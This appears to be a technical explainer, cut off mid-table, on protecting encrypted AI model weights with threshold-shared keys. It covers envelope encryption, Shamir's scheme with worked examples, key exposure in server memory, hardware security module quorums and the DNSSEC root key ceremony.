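# Exposure of a Threshold-Shared Model-Weight Key When It Is Reassembled

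## The encrypted weight file and its split key

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts. The model's architecture specifies how to combine them with an input to compute an output. To keep the weights secret, a developer can encrypt the file that holds them and split the decryption key into shares held by different people or devices. In a threshold split, any t of the n shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The mathematics dates from 1979 and remains sound. But splitting protects the key only while it is not in use, and a machine serving the model needs the key whenever it loads the weights.

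Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of a whole training run in a form that anyone can copy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. A thief gets the capabilities without that expense and also escapes the developer's controls, because many of a model's refusals and usage limits are in the weights, and a fairly small amount of further training removes them while leaving the capabilities intact. RAND (2024) counted only two other things that a thief needs, which are computing power to run the model and the architecture, or layout of the network. The computing power costs little compared with training, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one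 of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

Model weights are a discrete file, so a developer can gather the copies in a few places and secure them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. However, many teams help build a large model, which leaves many people with access to its weights, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper recommends limiting access to those who need it, for as long as they need it. A split key goes further, since no one who still has access can decrypt the file alone.

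An example model has 400 billion 8-bit weights, so its file is 400 GB. The model is large but not extreme. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models of its day at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Five holders each keep one share of the file's encryption key, and any three shares are enough to reassemble the key.

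### Envelope encryption

In most arrangements, one key encrypts the 400 GB weight file, a second key encrypts the first, and the five holders split only the second.

The weight key is the one that encrypts the file. It is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, and it is typically 32 bytes long. The wrapping key encrypts ("wraps") the weight key. Cloud providers call the two a data encryption key and a key encryption key, and they call the practice envelope encryption. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the procedure, which for a weight file runs as follows:

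1. The developer's machine generates a random weight key and encrypts the file with it. Google Cloud recommends the AES-256 cipher in Galois/Counter Mode, which also produces a tag that exposes any later alteration.
2. The wrapping key encrypts the weight key.
3. The developer stores the encrypted file and the wrapped weight key, usually side by side, and keeps no plain copy of the weight key.

To read the file, a machine fetches both items, has the weight key unwrapped, and decrypts the file with it.

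Encrypting the weight key with a second key, the wrapping key, is practical because services that guard keys are built to handle small inputs. Google Cloud's accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so encrypting the weight file directly would take about 6.1 million requests. Replacing a wrapping key also takes little work. The owner re-encrypts only the small data keys and leaves the large files alone, according to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. One wrapping key can cover many weight keys, such as a separate weight key for each version of a model.

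A thief who obtains the wrapping key can decrypt every weight key it protects. Unwrapping also always leaves a weight key in plain form on some machine, and that key alone is enough to decrypt the file. If a thief copies the weight key there, replacing the wrapping key doesn't help. The developer can re-encrypt the file under a new weight key, but the thief can still use the old key to decrypt any copy of the old file they already have.

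Further layers of wrapping would not remove the problem either. However many keys encrypt other keys, AWS notes, one at the top has to stay in plain form, or nobody could open anything below it. Deciding who holds that top key is the question that envelope encryption leaves over, and designers of encrypted weight formats tend to hand it to someone else. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, extend Safetensors, a common file format for publishing language models, so that every tensor (each matrix of weights) has its own random key, wrapped under one master key. Their threat model gives the attacker the complete file and none of the keys. It then assumes a trustworthy key broker, the server that releases keys to authorised machines, and places the broker's protection out of scope. (The file's header stays readable, so that existing software can index it. Anyone who copies the file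 therefore learns the names and shapes of the tensors, which is a good part of the architecture.)

Pattern Labs and Anthropic show what can go wrong with a single trusted key service. Suppose an attacker takes over the administrator account of a model owner who keeps everything with one cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds the key that protects them, edits the key's access policy to permit decryption, and reads the weights without breaking the cipher. A three-of-five split prevents a single account from doing this, unless that account also controls three of the share holders.

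Encrypting the weights reduces what needs the strongest protection to a 32-byte key, about one part in 12.5 billion of the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the encrypted file to sit in ordinary cloud storage, with weaker protection than the place where decryption happens, because the file is useless without its key. RAND expected the size of frontier weights to make copying them easier to notice or prevent, but the key is too small for defenders to have that advantage. An attacker who took the encrypted file months ago can finish the theft by sending out the key in one short message.

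### Shamir's scheme

Simply cutting a key into pieces is a bad way to divide it. *Secret sharing*, a chapter of university course notes on cryptography, gives the example of a secret cut in two, where each holder already knows half of the bits. For a 256-bit key, that leaves 128 bits to guess. With more pieces, holders who pool all but one have even fewer bits to guess, and the key can't be reassembled if any piece is lost.

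Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, notes that a single well-guarded copy of a key is the most secret arrangement, but one breakdown, death or act of sabotage makes the data inaccessible. Extra copies solve that problem but give a thief more chances to steal the key. Shamir's scheme avoids both problems, and it protects most evenly against loss and theft when n = 2t − 1, as when any three of five shares recover the key. The owner can then lose two shares and still recover the key, while a thief who has two of the remaining three cannot.

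Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and t points fix a polynomial of degree t − 1. For a threshold of three, the dealer, who splits the secret, makes it the constant term of a quadratic, picks the other two coefficients at random, and gives each holder one point on the curve. The secret is the curve's value at x = 0, and nobody receives that point. All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than both the secret and the number of shares, so only the remainder after division by that prime is kept.

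For example, let the prime be 97, the secret 42 and the random coefficients 17 and 5, so that f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

| Holder (x) | 42 + 17x + 5x² | Share (remainder modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 138 | 41 |
| 4 | 190 | 93 |
| 5 | 252 | 58 |

Now holders 1, 3 and 5 send their shares to a combiner, the machine that puts shares together. It has no need to work out the whole curve. Lagrange's interpolation formula gives the value at x = 0 directly, as a weighted sum of the shares. The coefficient for holder i is the product, over each other participant j, of j / (j − i):

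- Holder 1: (3 × 5) / (2 × 4) = 15/8, which is 14 modulo 97
- Holder 3: (1 × 5) / (−2 × 2) = −5/4, which is 23 modulo 97
- Holder 5: (1 × 3) / (−4 × −2) = 3/8, which is 61 modulo 97

Dividing by 8 modulo 97 means multiplying by 85, because 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than 7 × 97. In the same way, dividing by 4 means multiplying by 73. The combiner then computes

14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5377 = 55 × 97 + 42,

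and the remainder, 42, is the secret. The coefficients depend only on which holders took part, so they can be public.

Suppose instead that only holders 1 and 3 collude. Their part of the sum is 14 × 64 + 23 × 41 = 1839, which is 93 modulo 97. They know that the secret equals 93 + 61y modulo 97, where y is the share they lack. As y runs from 0 to 96, the secret takes each of the 97 possible values exactly once. For example, it is 42 if y is 58 and 78 if y is 57. A secret of 0 also fits their shares, since the curve 73x + 88x² passes through both of their points. The dealer drew the coefficients uniformly at random, so every value of y is equally likely, and the two colluders learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares.

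Shamir proved that any t − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power the attacker has. This is a stronger guarantee than AES gives the weight file, because AES relies on the amount of computation needed to find a 256-bit key. To share a 32-byte key, the dealer either uses a prime larger than any possible key or cuts the key into blocks and shares each block separately. Each share is about as long as the key.

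If holder 5 sends 57 instead of 58, through error or malice, the combiner gets 78 and cannot tell from the sum that it is wrong. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, point to verifiable secret sharing as a remedy, in which participants can check one another's contributions. With envelope encryption, a wrong wrapping key would at least fail the tag check on the wrapped weight key, but the failure would not identify the holder at fault.

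### The limits of the secrecy proof

Shamir's proof covers fewer than t shares in storage, regardless of who holds them. With a threshold of three, Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares so that the president could act alone. A burglar who collects three shares can also reconstruct the key.

An attacker might also collect shares over time, taking one this year and two more later. To prevent this, Shamir proposed replacing the shares periodically, using a new random curve with the same secret at x = 0. Shares from different curves cannot be combined to recover the key. The old shares must still be destroyed, because any three from the same old curve yield the key.

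The proof does not cover the moments when the key is whole, the first of which is the split itself. The dealer's machine holds the key and computes every share, so anyone who controls that machine has the key before any holder receives a share. Brandão and colleagues describe an alternative in which the parties generate a key jointly and no dealer ever has it. The mathematics also doesn't determine who the holders should be. Gekker and colleagues argue that the choice of who generates, holds and rotates the keys to protected weights has significant policy implications and should be settled early.

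The next step is reconstruction, which computes the whole key from t shares. Shamir's paper gives an early example in which a company's cheque-signing machine accepts any three executives' cards to "generate (and later destroy)" a temporary copy of the signature key. He added that the machine holds no secret information and so needs no protection against inspection, but this is true only while the machine is idle. While it signs, it contains the entire key, and if someone has tampered with it beforehand, it can keep a copy. The paper assumes that the machine destroys the key after signing. A combiner for a weight key carries the same risk, and an ordinary server has many places where a copy can survive.

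The proof also doesn't cover any later use of the key. Brandão and colleagues limit plain secret sharing to data at rest, for as long as nobody has to use the secret. A weight key has to be used to decrypt the weights, which must then be readable on the chips that run the model.

### From the holders to the running model

Three pieces of hardware security vocabulary recur in attempts to protect the combiner.

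NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages keys and performs cryptographic operations. AWS keeps the top-level keys of its key service in HSMs, and those keys never leave the HSMs unencrypted.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer. The hardware prevents even the operating system from accessing its memory. Programs inside the enclave can work on decrypted data, and debugging tools are disabled so that nobody can watch or alter the work.

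An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running in an enclave and on what platform. It identifies the software by a measurement, a cryptographic hash that a share holder can compare with the hash of a program it has approved.

Between its creation and its last use, a split key passes through these stages, with several alternatives for the step at which the shares come together:

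1. A dealer's machine creates the wrapping key and splits it, unless the holders generate it jointly.
2. Three holders send their shares to an ordinary server, which rebuilds the key in its memory.
3. Or they rebuild the key inside an HSM, which keeps it there and returns the unwrapped weight key.
4. Or each holder checks an attestation and releases its share only to an approved enclave. The protection then depends on nobody being able to forge the attestation.
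5. Or nobody rebuilds the key. In threshold decryption the wrapping key is the private half of a public-key pair, each holder computes a partial result from its share, and the combiner joins the results. NIST is still collecting candidates for schemes of this kind: Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, set the terms for submissions in January 2026.
6. By whichever route it was unwrapped, the weight key decrypts the 400 GB, and the weights go into accelerator memory (HBM), the high-bandwidth memory packaged with an AI chip.
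7. Archived copies of the file and the shares wait offline until someone restores them, perhaps years later and on different machines, and the shares have to come together again.

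## Rebuilding the key on an ordinary server

The simplest combiner is a general-purpose Linux server running a program that collects three shares, computes the wrapping key and unwraps the weight key. Erasing the keys afterwards is hard because the program's libraries, the operating system and any virtualisation software routinely copy memory, and the program can erase only the copies its programmer knows about.

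### One reconstruction, step by step

Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 send their shares so that the server can load the 400 GB example model.

1. The shares arrive over TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. The TLS library decrypts each share into a buffer, and the program then converts it from a text encoding into a number, usually with a fresh copy at each conversion. If holder 1 answers at nine and holder 5 at noon, the first share waits in memory for three hours. A second layer of encryption on the shares helps only if the server gets the key to that layer after the last share is in, for example from an operator's smart card.
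2. The program interpolates. The products, the running sum and the result pass through processor registers, the stack (the working memory of functions in progress) and often the heap (the pool from which a program requests memory as it runs). When a number outgrows its buffer, the library copies it into a larger one and frees the old one. Freeing memory makes it available for reuse but doesn't clear it.
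3. The program hands the wrapping key to the AES cipher, which expands the 32 bytes into 15 round keys of 16 bytes each. The expansion takes up 240 bytes, begins with the key itself, and normally stays in memory for as long as the cipher is in use.
4. The cipher unwraps the weight key, which now sits in plain form in an output buffer and soon has a 240-byte expansion of its own. The server needs it until the last byte of the file is decrypted. If the file comes over a 10-gigabit network link, that takes a little over five minutes.
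5. The program overwrites the buffers it knows about. In a language with automatic memory management, there may be others. Java's runtime can move an object and leave the old bytes behind, Go's runtime copies a stack to a new place when it grows, and Python's byte strings offer no ordinary way to overwrite them.

The exposure window is the time a usable key is in memory, and it lasts until the last copy is overwritten. For the wrapping key, it can be well under a second, because the interpolation takes very little computation. For the weight key, it is at least the five minutes that decryption takes.

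Some copies end up outside the program altogether:

| Copy | How it arises | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | The operating system moves idle memory to disk when memory runs short | Until new data overwrites that part of the disk |
| Hibernation image | The operating system writes memory to disk before powering down | Until new data overwrites it |
| Crash dump | The operating system saves the memory of a failed program, or its own, for debugging | Until someone deletes the file and every copy of it |
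| Virtual-machine snapshot | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, saves a machine's whole memory | As long as the operator keeps the snapshot and its backups |
| Log | The program records a request, an error or a variable | As long as the log, often on several other machines |

Logging an incorrectly rebuilt key can reveal the correct one to a single holder. In the worked example modulo 97, holder 5 sent 57 instead of 58, and the combiner computed 78 instead of 42. The unwrapping fails, and a programmer might log the seemingly useless key for debugging. If holder 5 reads the log, it can recover the true secret, because it knows that its share was too low by 1 and that its coefficient is 61. The secret is 78 + 61 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97.

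### Keys that attackers have read from memory

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that became public in April 2014, is the best-documented case of private keys leaking from running servers. TLS lets either side send a short "heartbeat" message, which the other side echoes. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check the length the sender declared, so a tiny message with a declared length of 64 KB could make a server return up to 64 KB of adjacent memory. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of the HTTPS servers among the million most popular sites were vulnerable at first.

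The internet company Cloudflare put a server vulnerable to Heartbleed online and invited the public to steal its private key. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that four people succeeded, although some had argued that private keys were safe because a server loads them at startup, into a part of memory that the flaw shouldn't reach. One of the first two sent at least 2.5 million requests and the other about 100,000. Cloudflare's engineers had found the key much harder to extract from a local test machine. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* attributes the difference to traffic, because a busier server leaves more intermediate values on the heap.

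One of the successful attackers explained the cause of the leak in *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. An RSA private key rests on two secret primes, and either one is enough to recover it. OpenSSL erased its pool of temporary numbers after use, but when one of those numbers outgrew its buffer, the library freed the old buffer without clearing it. This left one of the primes in memory, and it happened again at every new connection. The attacker found 242 usable remnants in 10,000 replies of 64 KB. A remnant needed only 77 of the prime's 128 bytes, because the rest can be calculated with a known mathematical method. A correction to the post adds that the memory allocator overwrites the first 16 bytes of a freed buffer, so the complete primes that other people found must have come from a long-lived copy that OpenSSL kept to speed up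 its arithmetic.

A weight key differs from an RSA key in ways that partly help the defender. An attacker can recognise an RSA prime because it divides a public number, whereas an AES key looks like any other random bytes. A fragment is also less useful, since an attacker with 60% of a 32-byte key still has about 102 bits to guess. However, an attacker who already has the encrypted file can try the bytes at every position in memory as the key. A server with 64 GB of memory has about 17 billion positions where an aligned key could start, and a single processor making ten million trials a second gets through them in half an hour. The expanded key makes the search easier. Its 240 bytes follow a fixed rule, in which any two neighbouring round keys are enough to compute the rest, and a program can look for bytes that fit this rule without any encrypted data.

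Flaws of this kind keep appearing, including in software that handles model weights. One affected versions before 0.17.1 of Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. According to *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could upload a model file that declared more data than it contained. While converting the weights, the server read past the end of its buffer and wrote neighbouring memory into the new model, which the attacker could then make the server upload elsewhere. The leaked memory could include API keys and other users' conversations. The attack took three requests and no login. Cyera, which found the flaw, counted about 300,000 servers reachable from the internet in its advisory, *Bleeding Llama* (2026).

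MongoBleed, a flaw in the MongoDB database, likewise let anyone read leftover heap memory without logging in. It became public on 19 December 2025, and Akamai's *CVE-2025-14847* records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws ten days later. Tenable's *CVE-2025-14847 (MongoBleed)* cites a count of more than 87,000 potentially vulnerable databases. OpenSSL had another such leak in September 2026, in DTLS, the variant of TLS for connectionless traffic. The library could send leftover heap bytes unencrypted if a timer made it resend one message while a larger one was only partly sent. According to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026), OpenSSL had reported no attacks and had not established whether an attacker could cause the necessary timing.

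Each of these flaws exposes only the memory of the vulnerable program. Running the combiner in a separate process from the model server and the database therefore protects it from over-reads in those programs, but not from over-reads in its own code or from someone who has taken over the operating system.

### Memory after the power goes off

An attacker with physical access can also try to recover the key from the server's memory chips after cutting the power. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) cut the power to six computers built between 1999 and 2007 and measured how quickly the memory chips lost their contents. At normal temperatures, the fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. When the researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C with an upside-down can of air duster, typically fewer than 1% of the bits had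 decayed after ten minutes without power. That is enough time to move the chips into another computer and read them.

An attacker can recover a key despite some wrong bits by using the expanded key, which contains the same information several times over. With only a bare 256-bit key in which a tenth of the ones have turned to zeros, the attacker would have more than 2^56 candidates to search. For 128-bit AES keys, Halderman and colleagues corrected expansions with 15% decay in a fraction of a second, and about half of those with 30% decay within 30 seconds. They also described how to extend the method to 256-bit keys. Their automated attack on BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, took about 25 minutes on a laptop with 2 GB of memory.

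The decay times were measured on old hardware. Newer chips lost their contents faster in these experiments, and many current server processors can encrypt all of their memory under a key that never leaves the processor. Halderman and colleagues expected such encryption to stop their attacks, as long as the hardware destroys the key on reset or loss of power. Anyone running a combiner should therefore check that memory encryption is on. This encryption doesn't protect against a flaw like Heartbleed, because the processor decrypts memory for the program that is leaking it.

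### The Storm-0558 key theft

In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft first proposed that the key was stolen from a crash dump, and people often describe the case that way.

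According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a signing system crashed in April 2021, and a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of events) let the key into the crash dump, which should have excluded it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network. Credential-scanning tools missed the key in both places. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account with access to the debugging environment. Microsoft called this the most probable route, but no longer had logs that could show the theft itself.

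The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider stealing the key at its creation to a quantum computer breaking it. It had no evidence that a crash dump ever contained the key. The company told the Board in November 2023 that its published account was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions. In the correction, Microsoft said it had not found a dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let key material leave the signing environment and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account.

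The crash dump explanation therefore remains a conjecture, though Microsoft confirmed that its rules at the time did not prohibit moving dumps out of the signing environment and that its scanning tools had limitations. The missing logs are at least as instructive for anyone operating a combiner, because a weight key may be worth stealing for years, and an operator who deletes access records sooner may never learn how the key leaked.

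### Locking, hiding and erasing memory

Linux lets a program lock memory so that it is never swapped to disk, and exclude it from crash dumps. A program can also mark itself as undumpable, which stops other ordinary programs under the same user account from attaching a debugger. These measures add little overhead and prevent the leaks they target. But a hibernation image includes locked memory, an administrator can override the settings, and a hypervisor can save a virtual machine's memory regardless of any locks inside it. A combiner should therefore run directly on hardware, with swap and hibernation turned off. Even then, a flaw like Heartbleed can still expose the key, because the program that leaks the memory has permission to read it.

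Since 2021, Linux has also offered secret memory through the memfd_secret system call. The kernel removes the pages from its own memory map, so a bug that makes the kernel leak data won't normally expose them, and a debugger can't read them directly. An attacker with full control of the machine can still get the key by injecting code into the program that owns the pages, or by changing the kernel. A virtual-machine snapshot also contains the pages. Secret memory protects only what the program puts there. The shares still arrive through ordinary network buffers, and the cipher still works in registers and on the stack.

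If a program overwrites a buffer and never reads it again, an optimising compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary. C programmers avoid this with functions such as explicit_bzero, which the compiler must not remove. These functions clear only the buffer that the programmer names, so any other copies of its contents stay in memory.

Go 1.26, released in February 2026, goes further with an experimental package, runtime/secret. The programmer passes it a function that handles the key. When the function finishes, Go erases the registers and stack used by the function and everything it called. It erases heap memory later, once the garbage collector finds that nothing refers to it. That would eventually clean up a discarded buffer of the kind that leaked primes from OpenSSL. The protection works only on Linux with common 64-bit processors, and elsewhere the function runs without it. It doesn't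 cover global variables, and a forgotten reference can keep a key on the heap indefinitely.

A precaution can also increase a key's exposure. Loop-AES, a disk encryption program, kept two expansions of every key, one inverted, so that no memory cell would store the same bit for long and retain a physical trace of it. Halderman and colleagues found that the duplicates made the keys easier to identify and repair.

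The most dependable setup is probably a small program that reconstructs the key once and exits, running on a kernel configured to clear memory as soon as a program releases it. This removes most leftover traces of the key inside the machine, but the key is still exposed for the five minutes the server needs it.

### A dedicated offline machine

Some organisations rebuild important keys on a computer that has never had a network connection. The holders bring their shares in person, and the machine starts from a read-only disk, has no swap and no hypervisor, and does one job. Afterwards someone switches it off and guards it for a minute or so while the memory decays, as Halderman and colleagues advised for laptops. Because nobody can exploit a network flaw on such a machine, an attacker has to tamper with the hardware or the startup disk beforehand, hide a recording device in the room, or corrupt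 the person who carries the result away.

The arrangement suits rare tasks, such as wrapping a set of weight keys under a new wrapping key, where only encrypted data leaves the room. It does much less for a model in daily use, because the servers that run the model need the weight key or the decrypted weights, and those servers are on a network. If the offline machine sends them an unencrypted weight key, the key is exposed there instead. Requiring three people to travel is also impractical when servers restart weekly or more often.

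### One look at memory, or a long stay

Careful erasure protects a key against a stolen memory snapshot far better than a faster program does. Suppose the server reloads the model once a week and erases everything properly. The weight key is then in memory for about 320 of the week's 604,800 seconds, so an attacker who sees the memory once, at a random moment, has about a one in 1,900 chance of catching it. For a wrapping key that the program erases within a second, the chance is about one in 600,000. If a single copy survives on the heap until the next reload, the chance rises to nearly 100%.

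Some single captures of the server's memory are more likely to expose the key than one taken at a random moment. A combiner program that runs only during reconstructions can crash only then, so any crash dump is likely to contain shares or a key. A snapshot scheduled just after each weekly restart would create the same problem.

An attacker who keeps control of the server only has to wait for the next reload, which comes within a week. Malicious software can then copy the key, whether the key is in memory for five minutes or a millisecond. Intrusions can last much longer than a week. The Cyber Safety Review Board dated Storm-0558's earlier intrusion into Microsoft's corporate network to between April and August 2021. An intruder who spent four months on the combiner would see about 17 weekly reconstructions. Rebuilding the key less often makes the attacker wait longer. Reinstalling the machine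 from a trusted image before each session removes a compromise of the software, but not one of the firmware.

A dishonest combiner is one that its operator or an intruder has altered before the shares arrive. It can load the model as expected and also send the key elsewhere, while the holders see only a normal request and a successful load. Verifiable secret sharing doesn't help, because all the shares are correct. The combiner can also use the wrapping key for something the holders never approved, such as unwrapping the weight keys of other models.

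It even learns the shares of the holders who stayed away. From the shares of holders 1, 3 and 5 in the worked example, the same interpolation at x = 2 gives

61 × 64 + 25 × 41 + 12 × 58 = 5625 = 57 × 97 + 96,

and 96 is exactly holder 2's share. If that share later turns up in the wrong hands, it is no proof that holder 2 leaked it.

On an ordinary server, the holders must trust the combiner's administrator, who can defeat the three-of-five rule alone. A developer can reduce this risk by having several people build and inspect the machine. To reduce it further, the holders need either a device that keeps the key inside it or hardware that reports which software it is running before they release their shares.

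### Why a copied key needs no quorum

The threshold controls who can compute the key, but not who can use it afterwards. A thief with the 32-byte weight key and a copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the weights on a private computer without asking any holder for a share or leaving an entry in anyone's log. A thief with the wrapping key can do the same if they also have the wrapped weight key and the encrypted file.

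A developer who suspects a leak may be tempted to refresh the shares, since that is the standard answer to a stolen share. To refresh them, the dealer adds a random curve that passes through zero at x = 0. In the worked example, let that curve be 11x + 30x² modulo 97:

| Holder | Old share | Added value | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 45 | 44 |
| 3 | 41 | 12 | 53 |
| 4 | 93 | 39 | 35 |
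| 5 | 58 | 29 | 87 |

The new shares of holders 1, 3 and 5 give 14 × 8 + 23 × 53 + 61 × 87 = 6638, which is again 42 modulo 97. A thief who has holder 1's old share and later obtains the new shares of holders 3 and 5 gets 50 instead, so refreshing has made the stolen share useless. But a thief who copied 42 itself still has the right key, because refreshing is meant to leave the key unchanged.

Website operators made a similar mistake after Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure replaced their certificates within the next month. Of the sites that did, 14% kept their old private key, so the new certificates gave them no protection.

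The owner of a stolen signing key can revoke it, because other computers decide whether to accept its signatures. *Heartbleed Revisited* reports that Cloudflare revoked and reissued more than 100,000 certificates after Heartbleed. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that when Microsoft invalidated its stolen key in June 2023, Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the mailboxes. Decrypting a file doesn't require another computer's approval, so re-encrypting the 400 GB under a new weight key stops a thief who has the old key only if the thief has not yet copied the encrypted file and the developer destroys every old version, including archived copies.

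## Rebuilding the key inside a hardware security module

An HSM can combine the shares instead of the server. The holders present their shares to the device, which rebuilds the wrapping key internally. The key never enters the memory of the server the HSM is attached to (the host), so the host's swap files, crash dumps and virtual-machine snapshots contain no copy of it. The weight key usually leaves the module, because an HSM may need an hour or more to decrypt 400 GB of weights.

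### How a smartcard quorum works

Each holder gets a smartcard or a USB token with a small chip. With five holders and a threshold of three, the arrangement works like this:

1. The module generates the wrapping key itself, so no dealer's server ever has it.
2. The module also generates an unlocking secret, splits it and writes one share to each of five cards.
3. The wrapping key stays in storage in encrypted form, and the holders take their cards away.
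4. When a server needs the weights, three holders insert their cards one after another, often with a PIN.
5. The module rebuilds the unlocking secret and makes the wrapping key available in its own protected memory.
6. The host sends the wrapped weight key, and the module unwraps it.
7. The session ends, and the module erases the wrapping key from its working memory.

The cards hold shares of the unlocking secret but no part of the wrapping key, so one set of cards can protect many keys.

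Entrust calls the cards for its nShield modules an Operator Card Set. The encrypted keys can be stored outside the module. HID Global's *Task 6*, a setup guide for software that uses nShield, places them in a folder on the host's disk. The cards hold shares of a token that the module needs to load such a key. Holders can also present their cards remotely. According to Entrust's *Security Worlds*, the remote card and the module set up a secure channel before the module reads a share. The computers between them, including the host, see encrypted traffic.

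Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards* explains that, with a standard nShield card set, the module drops the keys from its memory as soon as someone removes the last card that the quorum required. The keys of a persistent set stay loaded after the card is removed. Even with a standard set, only one card has to remain, so two of the three holders can leave with their cards while the third card keeps the wrapping key available.

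Thales' Luna modules split the secret that lets someone log in to a role on the module, or the one that permits copying keys to another module. The holders present USB tokens through a separate reader, historically a keypad device called PED. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, the module checks that each share belongs to the right secret and that nobody presents the same share twice, whereas a bare Shamir combiner makes neither check. In an older edition of the page, which covers earlier Luna models, the PED combines the shares and the module receives only the finished secret. In that design, anyone who tampers with the PED can capture the whole login secret, so a buyer should find out which device combines the shares.

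Thales advises choosing a threshold that the organisation can meet every time, with enough spare holders to cover holidays, illness and travel. If each of five holders is independently available 90% of the time, at least three are available 99.1% of the time. If the model restarts weekly, too few holders would be available about once in two years with a threshold of three, and about once in 12 weeks with a threshold of four.

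### Counting approvals instead of combining shares

Some HSMs hold the whole key permanently and use it only after a quorum of approvers has signed the request. The approvers hold no shares of the key. Each has a private signing key, and the module stores the matching public keys and the number of signatures required.

AWS describes this process for an older version of the management tool for CloudHSM, Amazon's rentable HSM service. An officer obtains a token that represents the request, the other officers sign it with their own keys, and the first officer submits the signatures to the module. *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* describes such quorums for administrative tasks, such as creating users, and for operations with a specific key, such as signing. The Swiss manufacturer Securosys also has the approver keep the private key, while the module verifies each approval against a registered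 public key.

Approvals have practical advantages. They can specify the operation that the holders permit, whereas three smartcards normally open a session in which the host can make many requests. If one approver loses a signing key, the administrator can register a new one without issuing new cards to everyone else. The signatures also record who approved what. But Shamir's proof no longer applies, because the key is whole inside the module at all times, and only the module's software and casing enforce the three-of-five rule.

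### Theft of the module and failures of its firmware

Whether a thief who steals the module also needs the cards depends on how the module uses the shares. If decrypting the stored key requires the shares, a thief who opens the casing and reads every chip still lacks the unlocking secret. If the shares only satisfy a login check, the module can decrypt the key without them, and so can anyone who takes full control of the module.

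| Event | Shares needed to decrypt the key | Shares used only as a login | Approval quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft while switched off | Thief needs three cards as well | Tamper protection must hold | Tamper protection must hold |
| Theft during an open session | Tamper protection must hold, or the loss of power must erase the key | Tamper protection must hold | Tamper protection must hold |
| Firmware flaw that skips the permission check | Attacker must wait until a quorum loads the key | Attacker can use the key at any time | Attacker can use the key at any time |
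| Malicious firmware | Captures the key at the next session | Captures the key at any time | Captures the key at any time |

A product's documentation may not show which column the product belongs in. "The module stores keys in encrypted form" could describe a product in any column, since the module may keep the decryption key next to the encrypted one. It is more useful to ask the manufacturer whether the firmware could decrypt the wrapping key with no cards present.

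Malicious firmware defeats every kind of quorum because it makes the module a dishonest combiner. The holders are even less likely to notice than with a server, since they can't inspect the inside of the device. With an HSM, they must trust the manufacturer and whoever can install firmware updates, instead of the server's administrator. That is usually an improvement, because an administrator works with the server every day, while firmware updates are rare and several people can supervise them.

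Recovery arrangements can weaken the quorum too. An nShield installation has a second card set, for administrators, which HID Global says is also used for recovery. If two administrator cards are enough to recover a key that normally needs three operator cards, a thief needs only the two administrator cards.

### The DNSSEC root key ceremony

The best-documented card quorum protects the root key signing key (KSK) of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses. The DNS security extension, DNSSEC, lets computers check signatures on the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from the KSK. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the domain name coordinator ICANN, keeps the KSK in HSMs at two secure sites, in California and Virginia, and uses it at ceremonies about four times a year.

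Using the key takes at least seven people in four roles, according to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025):

| Role | People needed | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Opens the safe room together with the witness |
| Internal witness | 1 | Opens the safe room together with the administrator |
| Safe security controllers | 2, one from each of two pairs | Give access to the HSMs and to the activation cards |
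| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | Unlock the boxes with the cards and activate the HSM |

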